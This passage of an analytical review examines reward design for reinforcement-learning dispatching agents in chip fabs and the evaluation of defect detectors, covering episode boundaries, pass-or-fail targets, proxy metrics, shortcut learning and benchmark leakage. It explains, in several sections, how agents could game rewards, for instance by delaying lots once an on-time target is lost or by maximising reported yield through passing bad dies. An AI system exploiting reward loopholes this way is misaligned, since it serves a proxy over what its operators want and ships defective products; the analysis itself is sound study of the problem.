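When most of the weight was on taking lots out, the agent with the utilisation reward had a shorter average wait (69.4) than the agent with the waiting reward (71.8). When most of the weight was on bringing lots in, the agent with the waiting reward had the longest average wait in the table, 157.7. This happened even though the agents with the waiting reward had an extra input for how long lots had waited at each pick-up point.

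The gap between 69.4 and 71.8 is small for an average of three runs, and with fast transport it reverses (109.5 against 106.7). Utilisation differed much more, with one agent keeping the machines busy 77% of the time and the other 52%, for nearly the same wait.

Kuhnle and colleagues could not identify exactly why the utilisation reward gave better overall results. They suggested that the waiting reward or the agents' inputs might be badly designed for reducing waits, or that the production system itself might be responsible.

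The formula suggests a more specific explanation, though they did not test it. The waiting reward scores only the lot the transporter is carrying, so a lot left in a buffer does not reduce the reward until it moves. A trip also earns more when the lot has waited less. Suppose lot A has a scaled wait of 3 and lot B a scaled wait of 0, and each trip adds 0.2 to the wait of the lot left behind. Carrying B first earns 0.50 and then 0.23 for A. Carrying A first earns 0.24 and then 0.48 for B. The totals are 0.73 and 0.72, but these agents discount rewards by 10% per step, which changes the totals to 0.70 and 0.67. The agent therefore earns more by taking the fresh lot first, and if another fresh lot arrives after every trip, A may wait a very long time.

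The utilisation reward does not have this gap, because it depends on all eight machines at once. If nobody collects finished lots, they eventually fill a machine's exit buffer and stop the machine, which lowers the reward for every later trip. A waiting reward could achieve something similar with a penalty equal to the number of lots waiting at each moment. Added up over time, that number equals the total time lots spend waiting, so the penalty would closely track the average wait.

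Mixing the two rewards did not solve the problem. As the share of the waiting reward rose from 25% to 75%, the average wait with slow transport increased from 91.4 to 97.7, and utilisation fell from 80.4% to 66.5%. With fast transport, the same change shortened the average wait from 118.8 to 114.1. Kuhnle and colleagues suspected that the agent could not work out how its inputs related to the combined reward. If they are right, a better reward formula alone would not fix the problem, because at least part of it comes from the optimiser.

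Leaving a task out of the reward entirely did less harm than one might expect. One agent received a reward of 1 for each lot it brought in and nothing for taking lots out. It still took them out, presumably because full buffers leave nowhere to put the next lot. The machines were busy 66.5% of the time, but lots waited 139.2 time units on average. Economic theory treats leaving a task unrewarded as fairly safe when the rewarded task cannot continue for long without it.

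### Where an episode ends

A fab runs continuously, but many reinforcement-learning algorithms need experience divided into episodes, and they maximise the reward within each one. Kuhnle and colleagues normally ended an episode after 100 permitted trips of any kind. They also tried ending it after 100 trips that each brought in one lot, or after 100 that each took one out.

If only trips that bring lots in count towards the end, trips that take lots out are free. The agent can collect extra reward from them without bringing the end of the episode any nearer. Kuhnle and colleagues gave this explanation for the lower stock of lots they saw, and for the opposite effect when only trips out counted. The average number of lots in the work centre moved in the predicted direction in every case:

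| Reward and transport | Any 100 trips | 100 trips in | 100 trips out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, slow | 12.9 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Utilisation, fast | 23.1 | 22.6 | 24.0 |
| Short waits, slow | 7.7 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| Short waits, fast | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

A rough calculation shows why the effect is modest. If every trip earns about the same reward r and the discount factor is 0.9, future rewards are worth about 10r at the start of an episode and nothing at the end. If that value falls to zero over 100 inbound trips, each inbound trip reduces it by about 0.1r on average, while an outbound trip doesn't reduce it. Most of the loss comes in the last few trips, but these agents had no input that counted trips, so they could learn only the average advantage of outbound trips.

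It is debatable whether this counts as gaming. The extra reward came from a boundary that exists only in the training program, and no factory owner wants an agent to respond to it. But with the utilisation reward and slow transport, setting the boundary at 100 trips cut the average wait from 96.3 to 90.0 and raised utilisation slightly, from 79.5% to 80.0%. Earning more reward this way served the wanted outcome, so it was not gaming by the strict definition.

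The same mechanism can also do harm. With the waiting reward and slow transport, ending episodes after 100 trips out raised the average wait from 80.9 to 83.8 time units without improving utilisation. That would fit the definition, although a difference this small could easily be chance. In both cases, the programmer's choice of how to end an episode determined which way the agent's behaviour shifted. Kuhnle and colleagues found no apparent effect of this kind when they ended episodes after a fixed amount of simulated time, because an agent cannot delay the end of such an episode by choosing one kind of trip over another.

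### A pass-or-fail target for late lots

Norman, Dawadi and Yedidsion (2024) gave an agent a narrower task in *Yield Improvement Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dispatch Rule Tuning*. They work at Applied Materials, which sells equipment and software to fabs. They simulated an area of ten ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the wafer to change its electrical properties. For each process step, one or two of the ten give a higher yield than the rest.

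An ordinary dispatching rule chooses the lots, and the agent sets only one number in it, a time T. A tool that is not one of the higher-yield tools for a lot may start that lot only when T or less remains before its due date. A large T moves lots through quickly, while a small T makes them wait for a better tool even if other tools are idle.

The agent resets T every half hour. Its reward for a half-hour step is

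w × P/N − 2,000w × F

where N is the number of lots started in that step and P is the number of those started on higher-yield tools. F is 1 if a 16-hour interval has just ended with fewer than 95% of its lots on time, and 0 otherwise. An interval has 32 steps, so the most the yield term can earn in it is 32w. Missing the on-time target once therefore costs as much as 62 intervals of perfect yield scores could earn.

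Norman and colleagues compared the agent with a fixed T for each combination of workload and maintenance. They tuned each fixed value to maximize use of the higher-yield tools while meeting the on-time target in every interval of the tuning runs. They then tested the agent and the fixed values on new simulated factories.

| Tool time spent on maintenance | Lots arriving per hour | Lots on higher-yield tools, fixed T | Lots on higher-yield tools, agent | Intervals on time, fixed T | Intervals on time, agent |
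|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21–23 | 38.9% | 41.5% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 8% | 13.6 | 33.3% | 39.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 11.3 | 29.9% | 44.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 8.2 | 34.7% | 52.6% | 100% | 99.2% |

Each row with maintenance covers 50 factories and eight intervals per factory, so at 99.2% the agent missed the target in about three of 400 intervals. With 10% maintenance it missed none and still put far more lots on the better tools, so the gain does not depend on missing more intervals. Norman and colleagues attribute the gain to the agent's ability to react within half an hour. The results support this explanation, because the agent's advantage grows as maintenance disrupts the area more.

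Average yield probably changes much less than the share of lots on higher-yield tools does. Norman and colleagues put the differences between tools at a few percentage points or less. If the better tools yielded 2 points more, moving another 17.9% of lots onto them would raise average yield by about 0.36 points. That could still be worth a lot of money on expensive wafers.

With 11.3 lots arriving per hour, about 181 lots pass through in an interval, and nine of them can be late without penalty. Because the target is pass-or-fail, the reward is the same whether all nine are late or none are, and whether they are late by ten minutes or ten hours. If a tenth lot is late, the agent receives the penalty for that interval, and nothing it does in the remaining hours can change that. Until the next interval begins, the agent could then increase its reward by setting T very low and holding lots for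 better tools.

The agent has the information to do this, since its inputs include how many lots the area is ahead of or behind the 95% goal and how many steps remain in the interval. Norman and colleagues do not report whether the agent used either loophole. They give the share of intervals that passed but not the share of lots on time, so an area that delivered 95% of its lots on time in every interval would look the same in their results as one that delivered every lot on time.

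Two things limit the possible damage. Lots that the agent delays in a lost interval may finish late in the next one and count against it there. The agent also controls only T, which cannot hold back a lot that is already overdue unless T is negative. The agent can let lots become late, but it cannot abandon one particular hopeless lot, as an agent that chose lots directly could.

Norman and colleagues write that the reward "exactly matches" the measures they want to improve, but the yield term differs slightly from its measure. The term averages the share of lots started on better tools in each half hour, while the reported measure is the share across all lots. Suppose an area starts four lots in each of two half hours, with two of each four on better tools. Half the lots are then on better tools, and the two scores add up to 1.0. If the area instead starts one lot in the first half hour,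 on a better tool, and seven in the second, two of them on better tools, the scores add up to 1.29, although only three of the eight lots are on better tools. The published gains cannot come from this difference, because they are measured by counting lots.

*Productization of Reinforcement Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Yedidsion, Norman and colleagues, 2025) describes the product that Applied Materials is building from this work. It includes fail-safes, retraining, and reward weights that a fab can adjust to choose its own trade-off. Adjusting such weights can have the opposite of the intended effect. With mixed rewards and slow transport in Kuhnle and colleagues' simulator, an operator who increased the weight on short waits would have made the waits longer.

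### Rewards for intermediate steps

When a penalty arrives 16 hours after the decisions that caused it, an agent has trouble learning which decisions to change. Programmers often add earlier, smaller rewards, a practice called reward shaping. *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing* (2026), a study of scheduling in a general job shop, notes that these rewards must not change which policy is best.

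The same paper describes two ways of rewarding an agent for finishing a set of jobs quickly. After each decision, the agent receives either minus the length of the schedule so far or minus the length that the decision added. Suppose the partial schedule is 2, 4 and then 10 hours long after three decisions under plan X, and 5, 8 and then 9 hours long under plan Y. Y is better because it finishes an hour earlier. Without discounting, the first reward gives X a total of −16 and Y a total of −22, so the agent would learn the worse plan. The second gives X −10 and Y −9, which ranks them correctly because the added lengths always sum to the length of the finished schedule.

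Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026), from Politecnico di Milano and STMicroelectronics, tested added rewards at the scale of a whole fab in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*. They used a simulator based on about a month of real production data and tested their agents on ten scenarios not seen in training. The basic reward covers six-hour periods and rises with the number of completed wafer moves and the load on the equipment. One version adds a reward for every decision that penalizes long processing times, idle time before the tool starts, and breaking a constraint that protects wafers from corrosion.

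The agent's throughput was 15.9% higher than that of a first-in-first-out rule without the added rewards and 14.0% higher with them. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. A rule that always runs the lot with the shortest processing time gained 13.9% without any learning. The added reward penalises long processing times, so it may have led the agent to behave more like that rule.

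Other results from the same study count against this explanation. Agents that trained on recorded data with only the per-decision rewards gained as much as 18.0%. The best agent, which first trained this way and then learned from the six-hour rewards, gained 20.7%. The per-decision rewards may therefore be more useful early in training than later.

The reward contains no due dates, which Yeganeh and colleagues suggest adding as a constraint in future work. Their main results are for throughput and two measures of how heavily the fab uses its equipment. An agent could improve all three by favouring lots with short steps, and these figures would not show that lots with long steps were running late. The fab is better protected against corrosion, because the software removes forbidden choices before the agent's decision takes effect, whatever the reward weights are.

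Yeganeh and colleagues also checked a proxy that engineers might use to choose which saved version of an agent to install. The training algorithm is designed to reduce the error in the agent's predictions of future reward. A version with an error of 1.8 raised throughput by 17.2%, and one with an error of 6.4 raised it by 17.1%. Two versions with the same error of 4.7 raised it by 12.6% and 17.1%. Training error therefore indicated almost nothing about how well a version ran the simulated fab.

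In *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers warn that designing a reward without loopholes is notoriously hard, and that agents may exploit unforeseen aspects of a simulator or its reward. Their own experiment, in a simulated waste-sorting plant, used a reward with a possible loophole. The agent that presses waste into bales is rewarded at every step for keeping the containers full, and also for pressing whole bales. If the reward for full containers were large enough, the agent would receive more reward by leaving them full than by emptying them.

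In this experiment, however, a fixed rule earned more *reward* than any of the trained agents. The agents had failed to maximise their reward, so their poor results are a fault of the optimiser and not evidence that they exploited the reward. Many disappointing results in this field could have the same cause, and an easy way to check is to compare an agent's reward with that of a simple rule.

### From test models to industry data

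In *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025) asked whether gains on public test models carry over to a realistic factory. The team, led from the chipmaker Infineon, used three simulated fabs. Two are public models: Minifab, with five machines, and SMT2020, with more than 1,000 machines and ten products. The third uses Infineon's data and has about as many machines as SMT2020 but more than ten times as many products.

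The more successful method was evolution strategies, which makes random changes to the agent's neural network, runs the simulated fab for several weeks with each changed version, and moves the network towards the versions with the lowest penalty. The main aim was to reduce tardiness, the total time by which lots miss their due dates. If the penalty counted only finished lots, an agent could lower it by never finishing the lots that are already late.

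Stöckermann and colleagues added penalties to stop an agent from reducing the tardiness of finished lots at the expense of unfinished ones. The basic cost is the tardiness of finished lots divided by its value under the existing rules, so matching those rules gives a cost of 1. If the tardiness of unfinished lots gets worse, the formula multiplies the cost by 10 and by the ratio of the new tardiness to the old. A similar penalty applies if throughput falls. For example, an agent that halves the tardiness of finished lots but makes that of unfinished lots 20% worse has a cost of 0.5 × 10 × 1.2 = 6, compared with 1 for matching the existing rules.

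This formula did not give satisfactory results on the Infineon model. Stöckermann and colleagues think the reason is that throughput is much harder to maintain there. They replaced the formula with

cost = (total tardiness / reference tardiness) × (reference throughput / throughput)²

The new formula counts finished and unfinished lots together, so it still gives no credit for leaving late lots unfinished. But it penalizes lost throughput far less. Suppose an agent reduces both kinds of tardiness by 3% and loses 1% of throughput. Its score, where lower is better, is about 9.8 under the old formula and about 0.99 under the new one, slightly better than the existing rules. The researchers made the change to help training, but it also changed how much throughput the agent could give up to reduce lateness, which a fab's managers would probably want to decide themselves.

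On the two public models, the agent improved tardiness by up to a double-digit percentage and throughput by a single-digit percentage. On the Infineon model, it improved tardiness by at most 4% and throughput by at most 1%. When the researchers tested the agent on various product mixes, for each measure it did slightly worse than the existing rules in at least one scenario. They suspect that training on more scenarios would help.

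Part of the difference between the models comes from the rules the agents were compared with. Infineon's experts had tuned a combination of rules for each equipment group, and Stöckermann and colleagues found these combinations the hardest to improve on. The public models come with simpler rules, whose results vary widely. In SMT2020, giving priority to the lot with the shortest next step led to about 40 times as much tardiness as a rule based on the time each lot has left compared with the time it needs. It also completed 21% fewer wafers than first-in-first-out. But in Yeganeh and colleagues' simulator, a shortest-step rule raised throughput by 13.9% over first-in-first-out. A percentage gain over one rule in one simulated fab is therefore a poor guide to the gain to expect in another.

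The team also tried a method that learns from a reward recalculated every simulated hour. It improved results only on Minifab. The reward divides throughput by a measure of lateness, so it can become huge in an hour when hardly anything is late, whatever the agent did. Averaging over the past 24 hours made training steadier, but in the larger fabs the effects of a decision can take weeks to appear.

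In *About AI-Based Real-Time Dispatching as Compared to Optimized Scheduling in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2024), Lendermann objects more broadly that researchers have shown that learned dispatching beats dispatching rules, but have not compared it with optimised scheduling, which plans many lots across several groups of tools at once. Fabs already use such schedulers commercially. Lendermann, who works for D-SIMLAB, the company whose simulator Stöckermann and colleagues used, argues that a series of separate dispatching decisions will be worse than a joint plan. An agent may also face situations that were rare or absent in its training, whereas a scheduler computes a new plan for each situation.

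Lendermann argues for this but reports no experiment. The argument may not always hold, because, according to Stöckermann and colleagues, a full schedule for a realistic fab might take hours to compute, and machine breakdowns and varying process times would make it out of date within minutes. Lendermann accepts that computing time is a drawback and proposes using reinforcement learning to speed up the search for a good schedule. A direct comparison on the same simulated fab, with the same time allowed for each decision, would resolve much of the question.

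Lendermann points out that a scheduler can include limits on waiting between steps directly, while a dispatching agent handles them only indirectly through its settings. If so, a scheduler's objective may have fewer gaps, though better scheduling would not by itself correct a bad objective.

### From the simulator to the plant

Very little of this work has reached a working factory. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) notes a lack of scheduling studies validated under real conditions. Its agent reduces lateness and set-up time in a simulated coating process based on a real one. The researchers rate the technology at level 3 on a machine learning readiness scale and say the step to level 4 is a demonstration in a real plant.

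A simulated agent usually sees the true state of the factory at once, whereas in a plant the news that a machine has stopped or that a lot is on hold may arrive late. Hoss and Klarmann (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching*, measured the effect of such delays on one simulated machine. They used two fixed dispatching rules instead of a learned agent, so that any change would come from the delays and not from learning.

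The study compared acting directly on the available information with using a software layer that cancels a decision if relevant new information arrives before it takes effect. The delay between observing the factory and committing to a decision was 0.85 time units. The table gives the average lateness of jobs, weighted by priority.

| Delay in information (time units) | Acting directly | With the added software |
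|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 | 12.11 | 1.08 |
| 0.1–1.5 | 11.21 | 6.43 |
| 0.5–3.0 | 13.69 | 13.07 |

The software helps only if the news arrives in time to stop the decision. With delays in the middle range, it cut the average number of invalid decisions per run from 61.8 to 48.7. Throughput hardly changed, at 0.1268 jobs per time unit without the software and 0.1267 with it. Jobs were almost twice as late without the software, which a manager who watched only throughput would have missed.

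Hoss and Klarmann's experiment does not show how much a learned agent's performance would decline. An agent like the one Norman and colleagues trained could be vulnerable because it adjusts T according to the number of lots ahead of or behind the target, and that count might be out of date in a plant.

Late information also causes problems when engineers retrain an agent on factory records. According to Hoss and Klarmann, factories currently record failed or altered decisions as generic disturbances. A record may not show whether the agent chose badly, the machine had a fault that was not yet visible, or a person overruled the decision. An agent trained on such records could learn to avoid a good decision because it once coincided with a breakdown. Hoss and Klarmann's software separates these causes by storing what the agent chose, how the factory's computer system responded, what the machine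 did and whether a person intervened.

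## Tests of defect detectors: when a better score can mean worse inspection

Defect detectors are easier to test on real products than scheduling agents are, because researchers can run them on stored images and measurements without disturbing a factory. Most published tests therefore use real objects, though researchers often damaged the objects on purpose, and few of them are chips.

### Rare defects

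Zhai, Shi and colleagues note in *Explainable AutoML (xAutoML) with adaptive modeling for yield enhancement* (2024) that only about 2% of dies (chips still part of the wafer) fail in flash-memory data. At that rate, a detector that passes every die is about 98% accurate but misses every failing die.

Suppose a fab makes a million dies, 20,000 of them bad, and can choose between two detectors. Detector A catches 90% of the bad dies and rejects 1% of the good ones. Detector B catches 80% and rejects 0.1%. In the last row of the table, a false reject costs 1 and an escape costs 50.

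| | Pass everything | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad dies passed (escapes) | 20,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Good dies rejected (false rejects) | 0 | 9,800 | 980 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Reported yield (true yield 98.0%) | 100% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 94.5% | 90.0% |
| Total cost | 1,000,000 | 109,800 | 200,980 |

B is more accurate than A and has a higher reported yield, but it passes twice as many bad dies and costs nearly twice as much. B would be cheaper only if an escape cost less than about 4.4 times as much as a false reject.

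Researchers who know that accuracy is misleading when defects are rare often report the F1 score instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of rejected items that are really bad and the share of bad items that the detector rejects. A detector that passes everything gets an F1 of zero, but B still scores higher than A. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad dies caught and the share of good dies passed, ranks A higher, though partly by luck. With 49 good dies for every bad one, it weights an escape 49 times as heavily as a false reject, which happens to be close to the assumed ratio of their costs.

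Most detectors give each item a score, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which the factory rejects it. If the score is a reliable probability p that a die is bad, and accepting a bad die costs 50 times as much as rejecting a good one, rejecting is cheaper when 50p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above about 2%. The threshold that maximises accuracy is 50%. The two thresholds therefore lead to different decisions for every die whose chance of being bad is between about 2% and 50%.

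Reported yield is an even worse objective. B passes 10,820 more dies than A, of which 8,820 are good dies that A would have wasted and 2,000 are bad. All of them raise reported yield. Reported yield is an unsafe objective for a system that sets the threshold, because the system would do best by passing every die.

Even a system that only chooses recipes could choose a worse one under this objective. Suppose one recipe makes 2% bad dies, and inspection catches 90% of them. Another makes 3% bad dies, but their defects are subtler and inspection catches only half. If there are no false rejects, the first recipe has a reported yield of 98.2% and the second 98.5%. A search for the highest reported yield would choose the second, which ships 15,000 bad dies per million made instead of 2,000.

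Zhai and colleagues' results show how little a single score can tell us about inspection. They tested their system on SECOM, a public dataset from a chip factory with 1,567 products, of which 104 failed. A detector that passed every product would be 93.4% accurate. Their best model scored 92.89%, which they call overall accuracy in their conclusion, although they name F1 as the measure in their method section. If the score is accuracy on the full dataset, the model did slightly worse than passing everything. If it is F1, the result could be good, but it still doesn't show how many failed products the model passed.

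An earlier step in the same study looks for anomalous records, such as those from faulty sensors. It flagged 74 records, all from products that had failed. Zhai and colleagues recognise that an algorithm can mistake a rare class for noise. If a fab deleted the 74 records as bad data, it would lose 71% of its examples of failure, and a detector that passed every product would be 98% accurate on the remaining records.

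### Good rankings and poor decisions

Researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to avoid depending on one threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defective item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

A factory has to choose a threshold, however, and a detector that ranks parts well can have no useful one. Suppose a detector scores 97% of defective parts above every good part and the other 3% below every good part. Its AUROC is 97%, but if the factory can let through no more than 2% of defective parts, it has to reject every good part as well.

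Real detectors have a milder form of this problem. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the car-parts supplier Valeo and at Intel, compares detectors on an industry measure, the share of good parts a detector passes when its threshold lets 2% of defective parts escape. The table gives some of the results on VAD, a set of 5,000 images of one product from a production line, with more than 20 types of real defect.

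| Detector | AUROC | Good parts passed at 2% escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DevNet | 89.0% | 12.5% |
| DRA | 88.6% | 21.3% |
| PatchCore | 88.0% | 16.5% |
| RD4AD | 84.7% | 20.1% |
| MSFlow | 84.4% | 26.6% |
| GLASS | 79.2% | 10.3% |
| SimpleNet | 69.7% | 5.3% |

DevNet has the highest AUROC in the table, but MSFlow passes more than twice as many good parts. Even MSFlow rejects almost three-quarters of the good parts, so it would be useless as a fully automatic inspector. If people check the rejects, it still saves them work, because they don't have to inspect the quarter of good parts that it passes.

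*IndusAgent* (2026) describes a detector with the same problem. It catches 95.4% of defects on MPDD, a benchmark of metal parts, but also flags half of the good parts. If 2% of a factory's parts were defective, about 96% of the parts it rejected would be good. For this reason, *LIBAD* (2026), a benchmark for battery electrodes, emphasises the false-alarm rate when 95% of defects are detected.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

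Even a detector with few escapes and few false rejects in a test may be using the wrong evidence. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the questioner's face and could not answer without seeing it.

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for this effect in anomaly detectors. Because defects are rare and varied, these detectors learn mainly from images of good products and flag whatever looks different. The researchers used MVTec AD, a public set of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, with each defect outlined by hand. They traced each detector's score back to the pixels that produced it and compared those pixels with the outline.

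One of their detectors, an autoencoder, learns to reconstruct images of good products and flags images it reconstructs badly. On bottles photographed from above, its AUROC was 95.0%, but the match between its evidence and the outlined defects was only about 26%. In one image, a large contamination sits in the middle of the bottle, but most of the anomaly score comes from fine details near the rim. The autoencoder could reconstruct the contamination more easily than some normal details. Another detector scored 92.4% on zippers, mostly by responding to the boundary between the fabric and the white background.

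The 26% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the match is a cosine similarity, which is also low if a detector uses only a small part of the defect. A detector that used one-sixteenth of the outlined defect and nothing outside it would score 25%. The images of bottles and zippers are more convincing, but a stronger test is to change something irrelevant and see whether the detector fails.

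Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, ran this test on D2Neighbors, their simplest detector, which measures how much an image differs, pixel by pixel, from the most similar training images. On five MVTec AD categories, it had an F1 score of 0.92 and missed 4% of defects. They found that it relied partly on fine-grained noise in the background. When they replaced the routine that shrinks the photographs with a better one that smooths out such noise, the detector missed 26% of defects and its F1 score fell to 0.80.

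For example, suppose the factory rejects items with a score above 10, and a defective item scores 5 for its defect and 6 for noise. Its total of 11 gets it rejected. If better, smoother images reduce the noise to 2, the total falls to 7 and the item passes. Good items score lower too, so someone who watches only the reject rate sees nothing wrong.

The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares small regions of an image with a memory of normal ones, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. Adding a layer that blurs the image before detection largely solved the problem. D2Neighbors then scored 0.94 with the old routine and 0.93 with the new one, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96. These results come from a simulation of what might happen after installation, not from a working factory. But a software update could easily change the routine in this way, and a test on images from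 the old routine would not have revealed the drop.

### Answers hidden in the data

Sometimes data preparation creates the shortcut. In this problem, called leakage, the test data contain information about the answer that a detector would not have in real use.

A contest with factory data seems to be an example. In 2016, contestants on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, tried to predict which parts from a Bosch production line would fail quality control. The data came from 1,183,747 parts, with a failure rate of 0.6%, according to *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026). Bosch avoided the trap of accuracy by scoring entries with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for passing everything. (It would still prefer detector B to detector A, by 0.87 to 0.76.)

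Pavlyshenko (2016), in *Machine Learning, Linear and Bayesian Models for Logistic Regression in Failure Detection*, trained a model on the 500 most useful of more than 4,000 inputs and reached an AUROC of 75%. Adding four "magic features", which contestants had derived from the parts' identification numbers, raised the AUROC to 91%.

An identification number cannot make a part fail, and Pavlyshenko does not explain why the numbers were so informative. Plausibly, they follow the order of production and faults come in runs, for example while a tool is out of adjustment. A factory could use some of this information, since several recent failures are a good reason to check the next part carefully, but it could not use the results of parts it had not yet made. If the model's validation parts were a random sample, its training data would have included parts made both before and after each validation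 part. Training on earlier parts and testing on later ones would show how much of the improvement a factory could get.

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) describe clearer cases from other Kaggle contests. In a search for artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organisers processed the files in label order and left the timestamps in place, so contestants could work out the labels from the file times. They also generated the artificial signals with slightly less numerical precision than the real background, which was enough to tell the two apart. A factory could make a similar mistake by photographing all its defective panels on one day and all its good ones on another.

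### Old and new benchmarks

The MVTec AD dataset dates from 2019, and the best scores on it are now almost perfect. *NFAD* (2026) reports an AUROC of 100% on eight of the dataset's 15 categories. In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) say that the leading methods often differ by less than one percentage point, too little for meaningful comparison. Their replacement has more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product, with transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes in lighting. MVTec, the software company behind both datasets, keeps the labels for some test images secret and scores entries on its own server.

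In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) trained the same method separately on the old benchmark and on the new one, MVTec AD 2. Its AUROC fell from 99.7% on the old benchmark to 63.4% on the new one. INP-Former summarises the normal parts of each image in a few prototypes, and its designers had chosen six because that worked well on older benchmarks. On MVTec AD 2, a single prototype did better, with an AUROC of 65.8%, so part of the method's design had suited the old test more than inspection in general.

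Image size may explain some of the fall. Liang and Osorio Rivera shrank each test image to 392 pixels across. The originals are up to 4,224 pixels across, according to *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025). A scratch 10 pixels wide in the largest images would shrink to less than one pixel. Baitieva and colleagues tested detectors on 12 kinds of product. With escapes held at 2%, doubling the image width from 256 to 512 pixels raised the share of good parts that PatchCore passed from 40.9% to 60.0%, but lowered the share for RD4AD from 44.7% to 41.3%.

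Detectors also score lower on other collections than on MVTec AD. *Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Amazon researchers built from more than 230,000 photographs of warehouse goods.

| Benchmark | Contents | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 15 products and materials, defects made in a laboratory | 99.7% (INP-Former) |
| Real-IAD | Industrial objects from several angles, defects made in a laboratory | 91.5% (*NFAD*) |
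| VAD | One product from a production line | 88.0% (PatchCore) |
| MVTec AD 2 | Eight products, varied lighting | 63.4% (INP-Former) |
| Kaputt | Warehouse goods in random positions | 57.0% (best anomaly detector) |

Detectors trained on many labelled defects reached 94.3% on the same goods, so the last figure does not mean that the task is impossible. That figure is also a poor guide to how detectors would perform in a fab, where every wafer arrives in nearly the same position.

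A high rank on MVTec AD did not carry over to VAD either. GLASS scored about 99.9% on MVTec AD, where SimpleNet was also among the leading methods, but both did worse on VAD than the older PatchCore and RD4AD. Baitieva and colleagues suspect that the field has fitted its methods too closely to one dataset, and they criticise two common practices. Some researchers crop the edges off test images, which removes false alarms in the background but would also hide any defect near the edge. Others stop training when the score on the test images is highest.

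The choice of when to stop training can greatly change a detector's score. On VAD, SimpleNet had an AUROC of 68.4% after a fixed 160 rounds of training. It reached 82.5% when the researchers stopped at the best score on a separate set of images, after about 12 rounds. Using separate images this way is legitimate, but choosing the stopping point on the test images introduces the optimiser's curse, because the highest of many scores is partly luck.

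Repeated use of one benchmark does not always have this effect. Sculley and colleagues cite studies of ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday photographs, in which models kept nearly the same ranking on new images despite years of competition on the old ones. But the new images were similar in kind to the old ones, while VAD has a different product and different defects. So the detectors may have learned MVTec AD's products well without learning much about inspecting other products.

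MVTec AD also has a far higher share of defective items than a factory would. Of its 1,725 test images, 1,258 show a defect, so a detector that rejected everything would have an F1 score of 0.84. D2Neighbors' fall in F1 from 0.92 to 0.80 is therefore worse than it looks, although the exact comparison depends on the share of defects in the five categories used in that test.

Progress on MVTec AD 2 has been steady but modest. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reached F1 scores of 57.4% on the hidden test images and 54.4% on the hidden images with mixed lighting, up from 53.8% and 51.4% for the previous year's best entry. These scores measure whether the detector marks the right pixels, which is harder than deciding whether the item is defective.

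Scores vary so much between products that the average would not help a factory that makes cans. Roming and colleagues' detector scored 88.5% on fabric but 11.6% on cans, and its score on cans fell to 0.4% under mixed lighting. Some of the defects on the cans are barely visible to a person.

Choosing the threshold is also a problem here. The detector's predecessor, described in *SuperAD* (2025), used labelled test images to choose the threshold with the highest F1 score for each product. A factory cannot do this for items it has yet to inspect. Roming and colleagues instead used only images of good products, setting the threshold at 1.3 to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the values in those images.

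### Defects that depend on the viewer

Neither MVTec dataset contains display panels, so applying these findings to mura, the faint unevenness in a lit screen, is an inference. Mura is probably difficult to detect, because even on MVTec AD, *NFAD* reports lower scores for marking the exact position of thin or low-contrast defects, and because the correct answer for mura also depends on human judgement.

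Baitieva and colleagues cite earlier research that found human inspectors can miss up to 25% of certain types of defect. Suppose 40 of 1,000 panels have mura that would annoy a customer, and the people who label the images notice 30 of them. Measured against those labels, a detector that copies them perfectly is 100% accurate, even though it passes ten bad panels. A detector that finds all 40 is only 99% accurate, because the ten extra panels it catches are counted as false rejects, so a manufacturer that picked the detector with the better score would get worse inspection.

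Taking a majority vote among several labellers catches more of the easily noticed defects than one labeller would, but fewer of the faint ones. For *Kaputt*, three people labelled each image independently and the majority decided. If each person has a 75% chance of noticing a defect, the majority will notice it 84% of the time. If the defect is so faint that each person has only a 40% chance, the majority will notice it 35% of the time. Höfer and colleagues found that their remaining label errors included defects too subtle for the labellers and cases where it was unclear whether an oddity counted as a defect, and both problems are likely with mura.

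A manufacturer could reduce them by recording how many people noticed each patch and how strongly they objected, then deciding separately how much unevenness to accept. The detector would then predict something closer to a customer's reaction. The match would still depend on whether the labellers viewed the screen as customers do, with similar room brightness and viewing angles.

### Setting the threshold by cost

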